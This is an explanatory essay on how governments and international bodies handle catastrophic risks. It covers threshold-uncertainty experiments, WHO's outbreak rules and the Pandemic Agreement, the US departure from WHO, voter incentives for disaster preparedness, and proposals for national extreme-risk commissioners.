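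In all these games the players knew the threshold. In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when they don't. In the basic version, groups of ten had to contribute 150 units between them or every member would lose €15. One variation made the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, and another made the threshold uncertain, between 100 and 200 units. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, players contributed much less and the groups nearly always failed to reach it.

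Suppose one more unit costs a player €1. If the group has 149 units and the threshold is known to be 150, that unit saves the player €15. If the damage could be anything from €10 to €20, it still saves €15 on average. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it. The unit is worth €1.50 to the ten players together, so the group would benefit, but no individual has a selfish reason to pay.

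With these figures, paying becomes individually worthwhile only if the threshold's range is narrower than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in 2014 and found that groups often avoided the disaster when the range was below a certain width, but that free riding was almost irresistible above it.

This is discouraging for early-warning science. Halving the range of possible thresholds from 100 units to 50 would be a major scientific achievement, but it would raise the value of an extra unit only from 15 to 30 cents. Estimated dates for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation differ by thousands of years, so a good deal of research could leave governments' behavior unchanged. The same research can still help a single country decide what to prepare for, because that decision doesn't depend on what other countries decide. It is safer to design international agreements that would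 work even if the threshold stayed uncertain.

Mengesha sees a similar problem among AI developers, who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how the others would respond to it. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file what they intend to do in specified scenarios. Everyone could then check whether others planned to act, without having to agree on the threshold. Mengesha expects resistance, since vague plans leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

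Students playing for €40 cannot show how states will behave. They spend their own money and see the result within about an hour, whereas ministers spend other people's money on benefits that may come after they leave office. States can also pay each other, restrict trade, build institutions and negotiate for decades, which the students could not do. So the failure rates should not be applied to climate talks or any other negotiation between states. The experiments do isolate a mechanism, though, and it is hard to see why uncertainty about a threshold would tempt governments to contribute too little any less than it tempts students.

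### What happens when a country reports an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on disease outbreaks, with 197 parties. Their modern version dates from 2005, after SARS.

Suppose doctors in one city see a cluster of unusual pneumonias. Their government must assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO can also ask the government to confirm information from other sources, such as news reports, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

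WHO generally keeps the information from the public and from other governments at first. It may share the information if, for example, it confirms that the disease has spread abroad or judges that local control is unlikely to work. The director-general then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. If the country disagrees, the process goes ahead after 48 hours. The director-general can issue non-binding recommendations on travel and trade.

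South Africa followed international reporting rules when its scientists found a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron, and told WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six countries in southern Africa, and dozens of governments soon imposed restrictions, although WHO advised against blanket bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the bans began. Britain removed the last African countries from its travel red list in mid-December because Omicron was already spreading at home.

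A government whose economy suffers after it reports a new variant may report more slowly next time, or invest less in finding variants. Suppose an early report saves other countries 100 units and the reporting country 2, but costs the reporting country 10 in lost tourism and trade. Reporting leaves that country 8 units worse off, which the others could make up with less than a tenth of what they gain.

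Forbidding travel restrictions would be harder than paying compensation, because closing a border early can do more good than harm and governments will not give up that option. Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets them go beyond WHO's recommendations under certain conditions. Reformers wanted to narrow this freedom, but the only change adopted lets the director-general facilitate talks between the countries concerned.

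### The amended regulations

That change is part of a set of amendments that governments adopted in June 2024 and that took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require every country to name an authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. WHO must also help countries get fair access to vaccines and other products. Governments rejected a proposal for an earlier, lower level of alert. It might have been the most useful change for anticipatory governance, since the existing alert requires an "extraordinary event".

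Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. A new committee of member governments is meant to help countries carry out the International Health Regulations (IHR), but it cannot punish anyone for breaking them. WHO scheduled the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026. Writing for the campaign group Third World Network on the opening day, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) argued in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that the draft rules of procedure would weaken governments' control over how WHO applies the regulations.

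Eleven countries rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. Seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, needed parliamentary approval first. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political objections. If WHO declared a pandemic emergency now, the declaration would therefore have no clear legal meaning in some of the countries whose help would matter most.

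### A pandemic treaty without its central part

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate, legally binding treaty, which WHO calls the world's first of its kind. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments meet, adopted it on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot yet join because governments have not finished an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines, tests and drugs that come from them.

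The Pandemic Agreement's annex would partly offset the penalty countries face for being honest by giving them something in return for what they share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies elsewhere used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. When negotiators met in November, Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

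*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposed designs for sharing pathogen samples and data. African countries want the country or region that provides samples and raw data to keep control of them, so that a company would have to accept binding terms before it got access. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with common rules but several routes to access. Both designs include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and an identifier that would follow each sample and any sequence made from it.

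Countries differ mainly over when a user's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would link access to benefits from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations on early research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to get their data elsewhere. The concern about speed has some basis, since Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists posting the virus's genome online in January 2020. But a company that can get everything freely has little reason to sign a contract later, when vaccines are scarce and every government wants them. A sensible compromise might let anyone see a sequence immediately and apply the obligations only if the user sells a product, provided the contract is binding before the research begins.

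Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for agreeing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and extended it to May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September they were still negotiating what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026), and the November round also ended without an annex. Even if they meet the new deadline, the treaty will need 60 ratifications before it takes effect, so it would have no legal force in a pandemic that began this winter.

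### The American departure

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and also stopped taking part in the treaty negotiations. The HHS fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* states that the country formally left on 22 January 2026, ended all its funding and recalled its staff. It had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions.

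It is disputed whether the United States has legally left the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's constitution has no general right of withdrawal, but the United States reserved one for itself when it joined in 1948, on condition that it paid what it owed for the current year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues that the country remains a member because it has not met that condition, with at least $133 million outstanding at the start of 2026. According to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the assembly met in May without an American delegation for the first time and suspended the country's voting rights for 2027, which implies that it is still a member. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* notes that dues technically continue to accrue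 while the country's status is unresolved. Argentina also announced its departure, and WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* records that the assembly took note and decided to take no further action for now.

The practical loss is clearer than the legal position. The United States is building its own network of health agreements with 35 countries. *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the agreements were due to take effect on 1 October 2026 but were not ready. Even a working network of 35 countries would leave most of the world uncovered, and the next outbreak could start outside it. American laboratories could still supply the vaccine, since one successful vaccine is enough, and manufacturers could in principle sign contracts with WHO even if their government stayed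 outside.

Most other governments still support the common system, at least in words. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. It puts the annual shortfall in preparedness funding at an estimated $15 billion (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). A group of civil society organisations welcomed the declaration but complained that it contained few measurable or time-bound commitments.

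### An emergency platform for other shocks

WHO's rules cover disease, but no comparable procedure exists for a crisis that affects trade, food and finance at once. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested an "emergency platform" for such cases in 2021, and in March 2023 he asked governments for standing authority to convene one automatically when a shock was severe enough. The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period.

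Governments accepted the diagnosis but did not give the UN secretary-general the authority he had sought. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked him to develop protocols for emergency platforms in consultation with them, and specified that a platform would not be a permanent body. Some had feared that the secretary-general would decide alone what counted as an emergency, or that a platform would intrude on the Security Council's work.

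As a result, the UN has no platform that starts automatically. The secretary-general can still call meetings and appoint people to work on a crisis, as with the plan to move fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz. The full proposal would have changed little in that case, because a platform could not have made the United States or Iran agree. It could save time in a crisis where governments are willing to help but have not settled who should meet, or when.

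### Which catastrophes have a treaty

Rhodes and Kemp first surveyed the international arrangements for each major catastrophic risk in 2019. They found clusters of often weak rules around a few risks and very little around the rest. No central body has the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them. The table follows their survey, with recent changes added.

| Risk | Main arrangement | Main gap |
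|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Several treaties, including one against the spread of nuclear weapons | No treaty has limited American and Russian arsenals since New START expired in February 2026 |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | Countries set their own pledges |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations | Pandemic Agreement not in force |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A treaty banning each | No inspections for biological weapons |
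| Asteroids | Expert networks linked to the UN | Preparation for an impact |
| Advanced AI | No treaty on catastrophic uses | Human-level systems, cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons |
| Solar geoengineering | No dedicated treaty | Almost everything |
| Supervolcanoes | Scientific networks | Almost everything beyond monitoring |
| Nitrogen, phosphorus and aerosol pollution | Few or no global rules | Almost everything |

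The survey's AI row is now somewhat out of date. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature, but the treaty deals mainly with human rights and democracy and does not cover national defence. For cyberwarfare, Rhodes and Kemp found only a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an agreement among six Shanghai Cooperation Organisation countries. Talks on autonomous weapons had stalled because the great powers showed little interest.

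The existence of a treaty is a poor measure of how well countries are protected from a risk. No dedicated treaty covers asteroids, yet the system for finding and tracking them works fairly well because a few space agencies can do most of the work. Many treaties have addressed nuclear war, and the danger remains. The absence of binding rules matters far more where protection depends on every country's effort or on the weakest country's, so it looks worse for dangerous biological research than for asteroids.

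Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) contrast asteroids with the Atlantic circulation in *A system under stress*. A collapse of the currents has no equivalent of the asteroid network's 1% threshold, although they consider it far more likely than an impact. The contrast is fair, but the asteroid procedure would be hard to copy. A deflection mission needs only one capable country, whereas protecting the circulation means cutting emissions almost everywhere, so crossing a 1% threshold would not by itself give any government a reason to act.

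Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which governments would agree in advance to step up their efforts quickly if early warnings of a catastrophic change appeared. Such a treaty would replace an unknown natural threshold with one that everybody could measure. Scientific disputes would shift to the indicator, because a country facing a large bill would have a strong reason to question the data. Indirect records of the Atlantic circulation, for example, are much too contested to trigger deep emissions cuts, but they could reasonably trigger cheaper steps, such as more ocean measurements and talks about how to share food if Europe's harvests failed.

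## Why governments do not act on warnings

A government can measure an ocean current or plan for a bad harvest at little cost and without another country's consent. Governments often neglect even steps like these, largely because of who pays for them and who notices the benefit.

Suppose a minister can spend €100 million on reservoirs that would prevent €2 billion of damage in a flood with a 2% chance of happening in any year. On average the reservoirs save €40 million a year, so they pay for themselves in two and a half years. But there is only about an 8% chance that the flood will come within the minister's four-year term. The farmers who lose their land know who took it, but the townspeople whose houses would have flooded don't realize that the reservoirs protect them, even if the flood comes and the reservoirs hold, because all they see is a week of rain.

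Ministers have little incentive to build flood defences, because a flood will probably not come during their term, and they can hand out relief money if one does. They have even less incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because many of the people they would protect live abroad or have not been born, and so cannot vote for them.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters create this incentive. Healy and Malhotra matched county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending and recorded damage in about 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

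An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the vote for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

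Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle. Including later cycles, with allowances for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15. Their standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might return less.

One of their results makes it less clear that voters are short-sighted. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris. They may therefore have been responding to direct payments more than to relief in general. Too little preparedness money went to individuals to show whether voters would reward that too.

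Later surveys suggest that people do want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Overall, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most still supported more spending on prevention when it meant higher taxes. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

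Living through a disaster does not seem to make people more willing to pay for preparedness, according to a survey of 2,618 Americans in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021). Information about a flood dam's cost and the damage it would prevent did affect support, about equally among supporters of both parties.

These findings are compatible with the election results, because people can favour prevention and still fail to reward it if they never hear about it. Politicians may then wrongly conclude that voters care little about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, while the survey experiment in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found equal interest in the two. Politicians could correct this fairly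 easily by publicising what they prevent. But the evidence comes from one country and concerns familiar disasters such as floods and epidemics, so it may not apply to a nuclear winter.

### How officials see the problem

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work covered AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and campaign groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020, so some participants described governments' failings just before the COVID-19 pandemic. One adviser feared in late 2019 that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001.

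Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would work, and they blamed incentives and overload more than ignorance. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time to think beyond the next task.

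Vocabulary is another obstacle. When a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what that means and what return the spending will bring, and budget officials have no standard definition. One participant thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders. But small changes of wording can help. One interviewee persuaded a congressional staffer to alter a few words in a directive, and the change committed a significant sum to research on the ethics of one such risk, even though, he said, the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the issue.

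Nathan and Hyams recruited their participants through trusted contacts and referrals, so these views may not be typical. But if officials neglect catastrophic risks mainly because they are busy with other work, a deadline or a dedicated member of staff might help a good deal. Neither would do much about rivalry between great powers, which several participants also described.

### Attention after Covid-19

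For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries about 28 risks. Six years after Covid-19 began, the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than that of any other risk. War had become much more prominent, and 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year. The World Economic Forum's survey shows a similar shift. According to Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026*, every environmental risk scored lower for severity in the short-term outlook, but these risks still ranked as the most severe over ten years.

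Some decline in concern was natural once the emergency had passed, and an opinion survey does not show what governments spend. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026) is a better guide to their conduct. It examines how far governments follow principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2014. Before Covid-19, 26 of the 27 governments that answered had identified a pandemic as a critical risk, but only seven had assessed a coronavirus pandemic, while 21 had assessed an influenza pandemic. The OECD concludes that a key difficulty was turning such assessments into stockpiles and spare capacity. In Latvia, requests for money to maintain the state's reserves went unfunded for four years, and when the pandemic came the country had to obtain protective equipment through its defence sector.

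Governments may also be learning less from their crises. Fifteen of the 27 governments (56%) had reviewed their policies after a recent crisis other than Covid-19, compared with 26 of 36 (72%) in the 2016 survey. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, which could explain part of the fall. Only 12 governments had a body that holds officials to account for managing such risks, and only one reported that its body could fine an agency.

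South Korea did learn from a smaller disaster. After an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government adopted 48 reforms covering testing, contact tracing and treatment. It then managed the first waves of Covid-19, until late 2020, without closing businesses or ordering people to stay at home. The government made these reforms while officials still remembered what had gone wrong, and the new laboratories and procedures remained after public interest faded.

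### False alarms and the preparedness paradox

In 2009 the French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new strain of influenza. The disease proved much milder than feared, fewer than one in ten people took the vaccine, and the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was mocked for years. France also held about a billion surgical masks in reserve at the time. By early 2020 it had about 117 million, because officials had let masks expire without replacing them and had made employers responsible for their own supplies. The embarrassment of 2009 probably contributed to this neglect, but so did pressure on budgets, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

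The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution makes the danger look imaginary. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and could have read 2000 as 1900. Repairs cost an estimated $100 billion in the United States. When 2000 arrived with only minor failures, many people decided the threat had been a hoax, although programmers had found and fixed many real faults. But Italy and other countries that had started late and spent far less also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted.

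Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is less clear than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The main evidence comes from American weather:

- In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths.
- In 1998, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that hurricane evacuations that had proved unnecessary had little influence on whether people in South Carolina left the next time.
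- In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. People's beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter.

False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence doesn't support withholding a warning to protect the public's trust. The evidence also shows little about how treasuries and ministers react, which matters more when a country is deciding whether to keep a reserve. Forecasters can limit the damage by stating a probability and explaining beforehand that most alarms at that level will be false. Afterwards, an independent review could try to establish whether the danger was never there or the precautions worked.

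### A national body for extreme risks

Boyd and Wilson designed their national body for New Zealand by identifying seven weaknesses in ordinary government and setting a requirement to counter each one.

| The body should be | Weakness it would correct |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Officials favour the near term and plan from past events |
| Central | Each department sees its own risks, and nobody compares them all |
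| Coordinating | Protection that cuts across sectors is left to no one in particular |
| Apolitical | Short election cycles interrupt long-term plans |
| Transparent | Officials assess risks in private, so outsiders cannot correct them |
| Adaptive | Institutions defend their existing procedures |
| Accountable | Nobody has to answer for risks that cross departments |

Boyd and Wilson compared eight possible structures. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power, but New Zealand's existing team kept its risk register secret. A unit under the chief science adviser could lose its purpose when the adviser changed. For example, a series of reports on risk stopped after one adviser's term ended and a new government took office.

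They preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would be chosen for knowledge of the subject and would work with a committee of MPs. The commissioner would rank risks by how much harm action could prevent, have independent critics look for flaws in government plans, and publish the results. A law would guarantee the office's funding and require regular reports.

Appointing an independent commissioner deals well with secrecy and divided responsibility but less well with indifference. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that a government can ignore a commissioner, as New Zealand's governments sometimes seem to ignore the commissioner for the environment. Independence makes a commissioner's warnings more credible, but it doesn't give the commissioner any control over the budget.

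Wales has tried something similar with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider long-term effects. A commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. The best-known case is a £1.6 billion motorway near Newport, which the commissioner opposed and the Welsh first minister cancelled in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and environmental damage, so the project might have failed without the commissioner. When parents tried to use the Act against a school closure, a High Court judge called its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Act also did little for pandemic planning, since the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that all four governments in the United Kingdom had failed their citizens.

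Commissioners with more power have not lasted. Israel's commissioner for future generations, appointed in 2001, could delay bills by asking for time to examine them, and parliament let the office lapse after a single term. Hungary created a strong ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 it merged the post into a general office and reduced its powers. The cases are few, but they suggest that an office strong enough to obstruct politicians needs more legal protection than an ordinary law provides.

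Protected budgets have the same weakness. Mexican law reserved at least 0.4% of federal spending for disasters, mostly for rebuilding, but Congress abolished the main disaster fund in 2020. A fixed share can also keep funding work on outdated threats. It is most useful for dull, continuous work that no minister will get credit for defending, such as replacing expired masks.

A duty to respond is more modest and probably easier to sustain. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, the government must publish a response to its independent advisers' annual progress report, though it need not accept their advice. A similar duty for catastrophic risks would require a named minister to accept a warning, or reject it with reasons, by a set date. A trigger agreed in advance could also determine what action follows. Boyd and Wilson argue similarly for a public risk register, because once a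 government has published a risk, it must either deal with it or openly accept it. The duty would not change a minister's incentives much, but it would leave a record that voters and later inquiries could use.

### Who decides what counts as a threat

These remedies would give more influence to the people who identify the threats. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, both researchers in the field, warned that this community was small and unrepresentative, clustered around a few elite universities and reliant on very rich donors. They also argued that its definitions contained contestable values. Bostrom's original definition counts failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so it would include a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, alongside extinction.

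Cremer and Kemp also worry that extreme stakes can seem to justify extreme measures. They cite an essay in which Bostrom considers whether universal surveillance might be necessary if technology made mass destruction easy for individuals, and point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They acknowledge that some people read the essay as a thought experiment, but note that it appeared in a policy journal and that Bostrom promoted its ideas to a wide audience.

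Emergency powers can outgrow the emergency. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament repealed that law in June, but the government used further states of emergency for years. Even the congressional directive that Nathan and Hyams's interviewee counted as a success looks less attractive in this light, because an unelected outsider had steered public money with a staffer's help.

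There are good replies to part of this criticism. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values can agree on avoiding extinction, and a country can store grain without agreeing on what humanity's potential is. Researchers have also begun to treat overreach as a danger in itself. The 2024 scan of catastrophic risks, for example, ranked surveillance states seventh. Neglect is not especially democratic either, since few voters choose to leave stockpiles empty, and foreigners and future generations have no say. Preparation can also reduce the need for emergency powers, as South Korea's early response to Covid-19 suggests. Where governments still need such powers, the OECD recommends clear time limits and oversight.

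These replies are strongest for reserves, monitoring and drills, which restrict nobody's freedom. They are much weaker for surveillance or a ban on research, where a mistaken warning would harm people who never agreed to take that risk. Experts can estimate what such a measure would prevent, but they have no special authority to decide how much liberty people should give up for it. Cremer and Kemp want more diverse researchers and democratic judgement of the researchers' policy proposals. Boyd and Wilson's design leaves room for this, because they recommend surveys, citizens' juries and *hui* (Māori assemblies) to establish which risks the public will accept. They would let officials withhold highly sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, but that exception needs an independent check because officials could also use it to hide a poor plan.
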